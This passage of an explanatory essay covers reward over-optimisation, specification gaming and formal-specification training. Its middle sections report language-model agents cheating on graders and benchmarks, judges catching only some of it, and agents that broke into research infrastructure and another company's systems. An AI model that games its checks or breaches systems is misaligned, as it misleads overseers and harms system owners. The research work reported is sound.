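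Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the bad policies without the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small policy that people had checked. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88% in the pandemic simulator but 57% on a traffic proxy. Another scored 89% on a different traffic proxy but 45% in the pandemic simulator. Every detector scored below 60% in at least one test, and identifying those failures required the true reward.

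### Curves for a learned reward

Measuring the gap directly for the reward models that companies use to train language models would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

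They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they took the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one and defined d as its square root. The gold score R, set to 0 for the original policy, then followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

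reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α is the gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 it is 0 again, so the answer with the highest proxy score out of about 24 million has no better a gold score than the first answer the model would have written. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

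Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not worsen over-optimisation. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings, though the comparison covers only two sizes, and both policies had learned from human examples before the optimisation began.

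A limited amount of optimisation raised the gold score, in line with the theorem of Marklund and colleagues. But the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so a developer without the gold model could not tell from the proxy score when to stop. Adding a penalty for distance from the original policy had the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score achievable at a given distance.

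Collecting fresh labels is another remedy. If developers split the distance d into k rounds and train a new proxy before each, the formula predicts an extra βd log k, assuming the coefficients stay the same from round to round. This does not remove the loss reflected in α.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work gave no explicit law for it.

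All of these curves measure the gap between a proxy and a stand-in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since their experiment can't measure the further gap between annotators' choices and what people want. They also expected the curves not to hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

### A robot with a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) describes a small experiment that shows every part of the gap between proxy and objective. A cleaning robot works on a 5 × 5 grid with one disposal bin and four dirty cells. It can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. It can carry one unit of dirt at a time and must empty it into the bin before picking up another.

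The proxy is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, which starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that end up in the bin. The robot can therefore raise the count without earning any true reward, either by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it, since a cell looks clean as soon as its dirt is gone.

Before training, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covers all the dirt with the rug ended with an average sensor reading of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the one that delivers dirt to the bin ended with 23.9 and 3.6. A designer choosing between them by sensor reading would pick the policy that covers the dirt.

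The trained robot's reward was the change in the sensor reading plus a potential-based shaping bonus. After 500 episodes on one fixed layout, its final policy covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei reports a final sensor reading of 23, although two covered cells should give 22.

To repair this, Osei defined a cost of 1 for each covered cell and 1 for dirt that the robot is still carrying when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt then has one of four fates:

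| What the robot does with the dirt | Gain in sensor reading | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the gain in the sensor reading equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same holds for the whole episode:

sensor gain = true reward + cost

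This accounting identity is exact and holds for every policy. If something stops the robot whenever the cost reaches a cap K, the true reward in every episode is at least the sensor gain minus K. Osei subtracted 2 points from the training reward for each unit of cost instead of training a robot under such a cap. Covering a cell then earns 1 − 2 = −1, while delivering dirt still earns 1. The robot also needed help with exploration, because covering takes one action and delivery takes a long sequence of them. Osei gave it 20 demonstrations of genuine cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the untreated robot.

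The final policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Osei writes that it no longer abandoned dirt either, but the reported figures contradict this. The sensor gain was 3, the true reward 2 and the cost 1. Since no cells were covered, the cost can only come from a unit that the robot was still carrying at the end. The penalty for this is weak because, with a discount factor of 0.95, a deduction of 2 that arrives 14 or more steps after the pickup weighs less than the point gained from the pickup.

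The robot never received the true reward during training, which Osei presents as matching real deployments. But the identity also lets anyone who knows the sensor gain and the cost recover the true reward by subtraction. The sensor can't tell a covered cell from a clean one, so the cost has to come from something that can. In a simulator, the program has access to every action, but in a real building the designer would need a log of the rug's use or somebody to look under it. The method works because it adds a second measure and because the designer already knew both ways of fooling the first.

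### Agents that pass without doing the task

Language models now work as agents that search files, run programs and submit results, which automatic graders often score. An agent can satisfy the grader without doing the task. Evaluators measure how often this happens by planting opportunities to do so and recording whether the agent takes them.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tested nine agents in September 2026 on ten categories of task, from mathematical research to board games. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to use a chance to cheat, but not if it only notices one. In nine categories, the cheating rate is the share of runs or tasks with an attempt. The tenth measures how far the agent's probability estimates shift towards the user's opinions, so the overall figure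 is only roughly a rate of cheating.

A second set of figures comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the AI security company Gray Swan publishes results for each new model. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below come from two articles about the tracker. Those for the Claude models are from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and those for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

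| Model | Phan and colleagues, September 2026 | Gray Swan, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – | 18.6% |

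The three models with both figures did better on Gray Swan's scenarios, so part of the difference between the columns comes from the tests, but probably not all of it. Grok's rate is about a third lower in the second column, while GPT-6.2 Sol's is about 65 times lower than its predecessor's. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic probably do cheat much less, at least in the situations that evaluators think to build. OpenAI also found a drop between two earlier models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not state the rates, which makes the comparison hard to use.

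Cheating rates varied widely between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the nine agents in September, never cheated in five categories but cheated in 62% of the mathematical research runs, where it had to prove an open conjecture by itself. GPT-6 Sol never cheated on the software engineering tasks but cheated in every run of the timed calculation tasks.

The cheating rate also depends on the prompt's wording. It fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of a chess task to ask the agent to demonstrate its ability instead of to beat the best chess programs. Reminders to work honestly generally reduced cheating but didn't end it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them. A measured rate therefore applies only to a particular model, task and prompt.

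Tests with planted opportunities to cheat may overstate the problem, since evaluators choose hard tasks and leave the answer within reach. But models also cheat where nobody planted an opportunity. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an April 2026 audit of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, in which auditors read the run records and found that 16 of the 464 runs counted as successes (3.4%) were not honest solutions.

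Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce it with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of planted weakness. Inducing it was harder than the researchers expected, and they suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize reward hacking from one coding problem to another.

### Cases that nobody notices

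Most known cases caused no harm outside a test. Simulated cars waited on a ramp, a simulated floor stayed dirty, and some benchmark scores were too high. The clearest exception is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Phan and colleagues report that agents being evaluated with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into another company's systems, and that reward gaming contributed.

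In all of these cases, people discovered the gap because they had another source of information. Pan and colleagues had the true reward, Gao and colleagues had the gold model, and Osei had the contents of the bin. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that got "impossibly high scores", which only someone who knows what scores are possible would notice. A researcher told IT Brew, in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, that the CheatBench team first noticed shortcuts in an earlier study of freelance projects. People could examine the finished work in that study. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that researchers discovered most known instances after the fact. The known cases are therefore those that somebody was in a position to catch, and they give little indication of how many others there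 are.

An unnoticed case would probably look like success. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that failure in large models rarely looks like a collapse on the task, because the model learns to look good under evaluation. In the warehouse, suppose the sensors that mark the zone miss a strip along one wall, and the route along that strip takes 10 steps. The robot learns the route, collects 20 − 10 = 10 points and logs no entry into the zone. The designer, who expected 8 points, sees a slightly higher score. Checking the log against G ¬zone doesn't reveal the problem either, because the log relies on the same sensors.

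Software that reads an agent's records can serve as a second measure, but it misses many cases of cheating. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, tested language models as judges of several thousand recorded runs, in which the cheating agents had been prompted to cheat. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest runs, the judges caught 62% of the cheating runs when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when they saw only its actions.

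Suppose agents complete 1,000 runs and cheat in 1% of them. The judges would flag about 6 of the 10 cheating runs, along with about 50 honest ones. Without the reasoning, they would miss 5 or 6 cheating runs instead of 4. These detection and false-alarm rates are known only because the dataset recorded which runs were cheating, and they may not hold for unprompted cheating.

Hidden tests are another common safeguard for code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several detection methods with human review and found that a language-model judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, while hidden tests added little.

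Recent benchmarks make the gap between proxy and objective easier to measure by building a second check into the environment. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) contains 89 coding tasks with planted weaknesses and automatically records when an agent exploits them. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent can read the scorer in its workspace, and a separate evaluator recomputes the result on data that the agent can't reach. Outside benchmarks, designers rarely know where the weaknesses are and often have no second data set.

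People who deploy an agent without a second measure can't conclude much from the absence of reported problems, since a robot that cleans and a robot that hides the dirt give the same reading. They also can't estimate the rate of such problems from a benchmark, because published rates range from under 1% to 100% depending on the model and the task. They can try to create at least a partial measure. If somebody inspects 300 randomly chosen delivery runs in person and finds no robot among the workers, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce such a clean sample only about once in 20 times. The inspection covers only faults that the inspector can recognise, and its results have to stay out of training. Pan and colleagues warn that training a policy against a detector encourages it to exploit the detector's weak points, and the same would presumably happen with an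 inspector's report.

A warehouse can carry out 300 inspections, but a government that uses a trained policy to set pandemic restrictions can't first test the policy on a sample of pandemics. It has to decide based on the simulator's scores and its experts' opinion of the simulator.

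## Training an agent from a formal specification

In layout B, the warehouse robot walked among the workers because its reward penalized entering the zone less than taking the detour. The formula G ¬zone ∧ F delivered contains no such penalties. Manganaris and colleagues trace a way of training an agent on such formulas to a 2014 paper by Sadigh and others. Software converts the formula into a reward by a fixed procedure, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains the agent on that reward. The designer no longer has to invent the 20, the −1 and the −10. But the conversion introduces another number, and nobody can be sure of choosing it well without knowing the environment.

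### From formula to reward

The designer writes the formula and a labelling function, which reports at every step whether the robot is in the zone and whether it has delivered the parcel. A program then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few internal states that moves between them as it reads the labels of a run. The robot's formula needs three states:

- Carrying, where the automaton starts. It stays here while the labels show neither the zone nor a delivery. A delivery moves it to Delivered, and a step in the zone moves it to Broken.
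- Delivered. It stays here unless the robot enters the zone, which moves it to Broken.
- Broken. Nothing moves it out again.

A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton visits Delivered infinitely often, an acceptance rule known as a Büchi condition. On the long way in layout A, the automaton stays in Carrying for eleven steps and moves to Delivered on the twelfth. On the short cut, it moves to Broken when the robot crosses the line and stays there even after the delivery.

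Some formulas need an automaton that can guess. For F G up ("from some moment on, the pendulum stays up"), it must guess whether the current upright spell is the last one. The usual solution is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which restricts guessing to a few points. The agent makes each guess as an extra action, here by declaring that the pendulum will stay up from now on. If the pendulum falls after that, the run fails.

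The software next combines the automaton with the environment. A reward based only on the robot's position cannot reflect whether the robot crossed the zone earlier, so the software trains the agent on pairs of a position and an automaton state. With 400 positions and three automaton states, there are 1,200 pairs. To simulate this larger environment, the software takes an ordinary step in the warehouse, reads the label and updates the automaton. It does not need the transition probabilities, so the method also works on a real robot.

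The reward is then a fixed amount for each step that ends in an accepting state, here Delivered, and 0 otherwise. If the amount is 1 − γ, the discounted total lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the total in layout A is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90, for the long way and 0 for the short cut through the zone. In layout B, the long way takes 20 steps and its total is 0.83, while the short cut's is still 0. Any standard algorithm, such as Q-learning, can train on this reward, and the robot now takes the long way in both layouts.

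Finally, engineers check the policy against the formula, without using the reward. If the environment is a finite model, a model checker can compute the exact probability that a run satisfies the formula. Otherwise, engineers can run the policy and count failures. After 1,000 runs without a failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of runs fail. Proofs about neural-network policies are much harder to get. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the tools that compute every state such a policy could reach have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems with accurate models, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

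### The discount factor comes back

Suppose layout A also has a 4-step route along the edge of the zone, and on 5% of runs a wheel slips and carries the robot over the line. The long way satisfies the formula with probability 1, and the edge route satisfies it with probability 0.95. But at γ = 0.99 the long way has an expected return of 0.90, while the edge route has 0.95 × 0.99³, or about 0.92. Training leads the agent to take the riskier route because that route delivers sooner.

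A higher γ fixes this case. The edge route is 8 steps shorter, so the long route has the higher expected return when γ⁸ is greater than 0.95, or γ is above about 0.9936. If the wheel slips on only 0.5% of runs, γ has to exceed 0.9993. The γ needed therefore depends on the slip rate, which the designer does not know before training.

Alur and colleagues find the same gap in published conversions that come with a proof. Each proof shows that a large enough value of some parameter works, but how large depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In practice, people set a large default and hope it is enough. Very large values also slow learning, because the algorithm must estimate rewards that arrive thousands of steps later.

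Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can solve the problem if the environment stays the same. Suppose the robot can put its parcel on a conveyor, which delivers at once but loses one parcel in ten, or wait for a freight lift, which always comes eventually but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving on each step. Under the specification F delivered, waiting is better because it succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for the conveyor. At γ = 0.99, however, the conveyor earns 0.9 and the lift about 0.01. Raising γ above 0.99999 reverses the order, but a lift with a 1 in 10 million chance per step would reverse it again.

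Their theorem covers every discounted reward, including rewards that depend on the whole history. In certain environments, for any reward and γ the designer fixes in advance, there are transition probabilities under which the policy that maximizes the reward is worse at satisfying "eventually" than another policy. A similar proof works for "always". The theorem does not apply if the designer knows the probabilities, and a suitable γ may then exist. A manager might also prefer the conveyor in this example, since the formula sets no deadline.

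### An action that fails once in ten thousand tries

Learning from samples is harder than choosing a good γ. Suppose the robot waits beside the zone with its brake on, and on each step there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the brake slips and the robot rolls into the zone. After 1,000 steps of training, there is a 90% chance that the robot has never seen a slip, so the brake looks perfect. A slip becomes likely only after about 10,000 steps. But over an endless run a slip is certain, so a robot that relies on the brake satisfies "always not in the zone" with probability 0.

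| Chance of a slip per step | Chance of no slip in 1,000 steps | Minimum samples for 95% confidence | Chance of a slip in a shift of 28,800 steps | Chance of a slip in an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 230 | about 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 23,000 | 94% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 2.3 million | 2.8% | 100% |

The third column comes from a bound that Yang and colleagues derived for a pair of environments. In both, the agent has two actions, one of which leads to the goal while the other leads to a dead end, each with probability p per try. Otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which action is the good one. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess, and in at least one environment the guess is wrong at least half the time. The chance of seeing no rare transition in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.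 To keep the failure probability at or below δ, the agent therefore needs

½ (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, and so N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For any fixed N, there is a p small enough to violate this inequality. So no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed number of samples without knowing something about p.

Alur and colleagues prove the same for "always" with a different argument. Suppose a robot can hold its position with the brake or the motor. One never slips, the other slips on average once in 20,000 steps, and nothing indicates in advance which is faulty. Suppose also that an algorithm guarantees, with probability 0.9, that at most 1,000 of the policies it proposes will be bad. Whichever method is faulty, the algorithm has a 90% chance of seeing no slip in its first 2,001 steps, and in runs without a slip it behaves the same way in both cases. The guarantee therefore requires a probability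 of at least 0.8 that it sees no slip and at least 1,001 of its first 2,001 policies are good for a faulty brake. The same must hold for a faulty motor. No policy is good in both cases, so these two outcomes exclude each other and cannot both have a probability of at least 0.8.

Yang and colleagues, working independently at the same time, proved for all of LTL that a formula allows a PAC guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps always decides whether a run satisfies it. "No zone for the next 40 steps, and a delivery within them" meets this condition. "Always", "eventually" and nearly everything else that makes the logic attractive do not. The theorem holds even for algorithms that can sample any state and action, which a robot on a warehouse floor cannot do.

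They then ran several published algorithms on one of these environments with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-best policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. An engineer with a real environment would not know which of these sample counts applied to it.

The impossibility result does not apply to discounted rewards because distant failures barely affect the return. At γ = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 accounts for less than 0.005% of the possible total. With a discounted reward for staying out of the zone, a robot whose brake slips once in a million steps gets a return of about 0.9999, against 1 for a robot that never slips. An algorithm that comes within 0.001 of the best return could produce either robot, although the first satisfies "always" with probability 0 and the second with probability 1. The discounting that makes the learning guarantee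 possible also prevents it from carrying over to the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that this holds for conversions like the one above, even those that enlarge the environment, provided that each step in the larger environment uses at most one real step.

### Ways to get a guarantee back

The simplest remedy is to give the requirement a deadline. A robot that works a single shift needs to stay out of the zone for 28,800 steps, so a slip rate of 1 in a million per step causes a failure in under 3% of shifts. Formulas with a deadline are learnable but clumsy to write in plain LTL. "Hold for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms, so researchers have designed more compact languages for these requirements.

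Another remedy is knowledge about the environment. Suppose the engineers know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. If a robot then uses its brake 6,905 times without a slip, they have little reason to worry that the brake can slip, because a brake that could slip would produce such a record less than once in 1,000 times. The engineers must learn the minimum probability from something other than the samples, such as the brake's design or a manufacturer's test.

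Some algorithms give a best-effort guarantee instead. They run for a fixed time and return a policy with a bound on how far it may be from the best policy. Yang and colleagues point out that the bound can be 1, in which case the policy may be as bad as possible. Other algorithms replace LTL with a similar language with weaker operators.

### Average rewards

Instead of discounting, an algorithm can maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. If the robot earns 1 on every step spent in Delivered, a run that satisfies the formula has an average of 1, however long the delivery takes, and a run that violates it has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying the formula, so waiting for the freight lift scores 1 and using the conveyor scores 0.9.

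Formulas about repetition are harder. Suppose a robot must visit an office infinitely often (G F office), and the reward is 1 for each step in the office. One policy always visits every 1,000 steps. Another has a 0.5 chance of staying in the office forever and a 0.5 chance of being locked out forever. The first satisfies the formula with probability 1 but averages a reward of 0.001 per step, while the second satisfies it with probability 0.5 and averages 0.5. Alur and colleagues show that any reward with finite memory that depends only on the labels can favor the wrong policy in this way. They left open whether a reward that also depends on the states and actions could succeed.

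*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) showed that such a reward exists for every LTL formula by constructing one. The reward tracks the state of the automaton and every transition it has seen, and uses these to find closed loops in which the agent can satisfy the formula forever. It gives 1 for every step while the agent keeps to such a loop, including steps outside the office, and stops if the agent leaves the loop. The robot that visits every 1,000 steps then averages 1. If a policy's average reward is within ε of the best, its probability of satisfying the formula is also within ε of the best, which discounted rewards could not guarantee.

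The paper also gives a learning algorithm. In round k, it solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, seeking a policy within 1/k of the best and allowing a 1/k² chance of failure. These chances have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

Nobody can tell when that round has arrived. The 2024 result therefore shows that agents can learn LTL objectives in the limit, but the earlier impossibility results still stand, and there is no guarantee about the policy at a given round, such as round 500. The construction also needs a huge number of states, because a memory of which transitions have occurred has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents for an environment with just 100 possible transitions. If engineers know which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, the reward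 needs only about as many states as the automaton. The proofs cover finite environments whose state the agent can fully observe, which excludes most robots with cameras.

### Reward machines and safety margins

The 2024 construction is an example of a reward machine, which Icarte and co-authors introduced in 2018. A reward machine is an automaton with a separate reward function for each state, so the same event can be rewarded differently depending on what came before. If the robot has to scan a parcel before delivering it, a machine with the states Unscanned and Scanned can give a reward of 20 for a delivery in Scanned and nothing for one in Unscanned. Combining the machine's states with the environment's, as in the 1,200 pairs above, makes this an ordinary reward function. The designer can also use shaping to add bonuses for moving from one machine state to the next, so that the robot is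 rewarded for scanning before it has made a successful delivery.

Unlike an automaton built from a formula, a reward machine can give rewards of any size. This gives the designer more freedom, but the designer must again choose the reward values.

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to measured quantities and real time. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, and its operators apply over time intervals. The warehouse designer could require the robot to stay at least 1.5 metres from people for the next 60 seconds, and to come within 0.2 metres of the delivery bay at some point in that time. STL also gives each run a robustness score, the margin by which it meets or misses the requirement. The score for "always" is the smallest margin over the interval, for "eventually" the largest, and for "and" the smaller of its two parts' scores. If the robot's closest approach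 to a person is 1.8 metres and it stops 0.05 metres from the bay, the margins are 0.3 and 0.15, so the score is 0.15. If its closest approach to a person were 1.4 metres instead, the score would be −0.1.

The score is useful for training because it distinguishes a near miss from a bad failure, and several methods use it as the reward for a run. But the policy with the highest average score may not be the one most likely to meet the requirement. A cautious policy that scores 0.1 on every run always meets it, while a policy that scores 1.0 on 80% of runs and −0.5 on the rest averages 0.7 but fails one run in five. Training to maximise the average score would choose the second policy. The score is therefore a surrogate reward too, although testers can still count the failures with the original formula.

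### What a single number per step cannot rank

The difficulties so far come from endless runs, but ordinary rewards also fail on some short tasks. Suppose the robot passes through two corridors, and the people who work there want it to keep to the same side in both, left or right, so that they know where to walk. Let a and b be the discounted rewards for going left and right in the first corridor, and c and d the discounted rewards for going left and right in the second. The consistent routes earn a + c and b + d, and the inconsistent routes earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the consistent routes cannot both earn more than the inconsistent ones.

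A reward machine can solve this by recording the first choice. An ordinary reward can also solve it if the designer adds that choice to the state. The limit therefore applies to rewards defined on a given description of the environment. A richer description can remove the limit, but the agent then has more states to learn about.

Abel and co-authors asked in 2021 which preferences discounted rewards can encode when people state them as explicit orderings of policies or runs. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, cite it among the research that found practical objectives no standard reward can specify, and extend the comparison to 17 ways of stating an objective. They say one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They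 compare whole rankings because training often stops short of the best policy, and a reward that ranks only the best policy correctly may then mislead.

Reward machines, linear temporal logic (LTL) and average rewards can each express a task that the others cannot. LTL, for example, only separates runs that satisfy a formula from runs that do not. In a warehouse without chance events, a policy that always acts the same way in the same state produces a single run, so a formula can only sort such policies into two groups. An ordinary reward can easily rank a delivery in 12 steps above one in 20 steps, and both above no delivery, but no LTL formula can.

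| How designers state the objective | Value of a run | Typical limit | Learning guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward per transition | Discounted sum | Cannot depend on past events that the state omits | Near-best policy after a bounded number of samples |
| Discounted reward machine | Discounted sum, with memory | Cannot match "eventually" for all transition probabilities | The same, in the combined environment |
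| Average reward per transition | Long-run average | Ignores anything that happens only once | Best policy in the limit |
| LTL formula | True or false | Only two grades | Best policy in the limit, or bounded samples if a fixed number of steps decides the formula |

Subramani and colleagues found that some formalisms, such as an arbitrary ranking of policies, can express everything the others in their comparison can, but they suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise these in general. They also point out that many methods for learning rewards from human choices fit a model that scores one transition at a time, and so assume that this form can capture what people want. A model of this kind could not learn the corridor preference, however many comparisons people supplied.

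### A formula for safety and a reward for the rest

Designers can usually specify part of an objective formally and use a reward for the rest. A formula suits a rule such as "never enter the zone", while a reward suits speed, battery use and smooth driving, which come in degrees.

One way is to maximise expected return only among policies that satisfy the formula with at least a chosen probability. In layout B, without the penalty of 10, the short cut earns 20 − 4 = 16 and the long way earns 0. If the designer requires G ¬zone with probability at least 0.9, the best policy takes the short cut on one run in ten and earns 1.6 on average. The threshold is an explicit limit on how often the robot may walk among the workers, which the penalty left implicit.

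A common way to train under such a constraint is to add λ points for each run that satisfies the formula. A fixed λ works like a fixed penalty. Here it must exceed 16 to keep the robot out of the zone, as a penalty in the original reward would have had to. With a formula, though, software can measure how often runs satisfy it and raise λ until the rate is high enough. In practice people do fix λ. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) ran a rival method on a grid task with λ set to 10, following the paper that introduced that method.

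Another way is to use a shield, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a violation. Suppose the robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and receives a new command every 0.2 seconds. At full speed it needs 2 metres to stop and can travel another 0.4 metres before the next command. The shield allows a command only if the robot could still stop before the line after carrying it out, and otherwise brakes. Each allowed command therefore leaves the robot able to stop in time at the next step, so it never reaches the zone. This holds for any policy, even a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the brakes, floor and position sensors behave as the model assumes. The safe regions in the ACAS X proofs are of this type.

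With a shield, the designer can drop the zone penalty and reward only delivery and speed. In layout B the shield blocks the short cut, and the robot takes the long way. If the zone blocked every route, the robot would stop and the parcels would pile up, which a manager would notice. The shield must stay in place after training, because a robot trained with one has never been penalized for entering the zone. Without the shield, its best route in layout B is the short cut, which now earns 16.

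Calculating which states are safe takes the most computation. The classical method divides the states into a grid, and Manganaris and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of measured quantities. With 100 grid points for each quantity, position and speed along one line need 10,000 points, but six quantities need a trillion. Engineers can instead look for a barrier function, which assigns every state a number that is negative in the safe states and can never rise above zero as the system runs. A neural network can represent such a function, but training it on examples does not guarantee that these conditions hold everywhere, so a separate program has to check them.

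Run-time monitors need even less computation. They evaluate the formula while the robot works and stop the robot when they detect a violation. For G ¬zone (never enter the zone), stopping the robot after a violation is too late, so some monitors predict the next few seconds and stop it early. These monitors can still miss a violation if the prediction is wrong.

### How far the methods scale

Translating the formula into an automaton is an early obstacle. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows as a double exponential in the number of basic facts in the formula. As a rough illustration, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 16 for two facts, 65,536 for four and over 4 billion for five. Typical formulas produce much smaller automata. Some requirements have no finite automaton, such as "Put back as many crates as you took out", which needs a counter without an upper limit.

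Brozovich and colleagues train a second neural network instead of building the automaton. The network predicts, from the run so far, whether the agent will satisfy the formula, and the policy receives the network's internal features in place of the automaton state. They prove that this loses nothing if the predictions are accurate enough and different automaton states lead to clearly different chances of success. On two robot tasks, a simple classifier identified the true automaton state from the features more than 99% of the time.

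One of these tasks involves a simulated four-legged robot. It must keep visiting a blue and a purple landmark indefinitely, go to a yellow one whenever it has visited an orange one, never touch a red one, and stay more than 0.75 metres from a second robot that patrols nearby. A run lasts 135 seconds, or 675 decisions. The policy chooses only the robot's speed and direction, and a separate pretrained controller moves the legs. The new method earned about 25% more reward than the better of two methods that used the automaton. The reward counts how often the robot completes the task, so it does not measure how often the robot touched the red landmark or came too close to the other robot.

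On a grid task, the agent had to complete some number of errands of one type and then the same number of another. The new method reached nine of each in four of five training runs and got stuck at one of each in the fifth. The competing method, whose automaton needed 137 states to count up to 15, did not get past two.

For tasks with many stages, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, use a language that combines goals ("reach this region") with conditions ("while avoiding that one"), in sequence or as alternatives. The software turns a specification into a graph, trains a separate policy for each edge and chains the policies together. When the policy for an edge fails too often, their program, AutoSpec, changes the specification. It may cut an unreachable part out of the target region, add a waypoint, exclude starting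 points from which the agent fails or add a detour. They prove that every run that satisfies the changed specification also satisfies the original.

In one test, the goal region included a room from which the agent could not escape. AutoSpec removed the room from the goal, and success rose from 15% to 85%. In mazes of 100 rooms with randomly placed walls and targets, the baseline method stalled at about 20%. AutoSpec raised this to about 60%, well short of the 99% target the experimenters set for each leg. Four legs in a row that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only about 66% of the time. AutoSpec also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to reach around an invisible wall. It needs some successful runs to learn from, so it could not help when another training method produced none on several legs.

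These percentages are estimates, not proofs, and come from 1,000 trial runs per leg, multiplied along the best route. A designer can still learn from them that about four runs in ten break the stated requirement, which a return does not reveal. Methods that learn from recorded demonstrations have reached more realistic settings, and Manganaris and colleagues list multi-stage manipulation by real robot arms and indoor navigation by a real four-legged robot. Many of these methods use the formula to steer the policy during training or operation but do not guarantee that the policy satisfies it.

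AutoSpec can only make a requirement stricter, so anything harmless that the original formula forbids stays forbidden. It also cannot detect when the formula omits something people care about, such as whether parcels are crushed.

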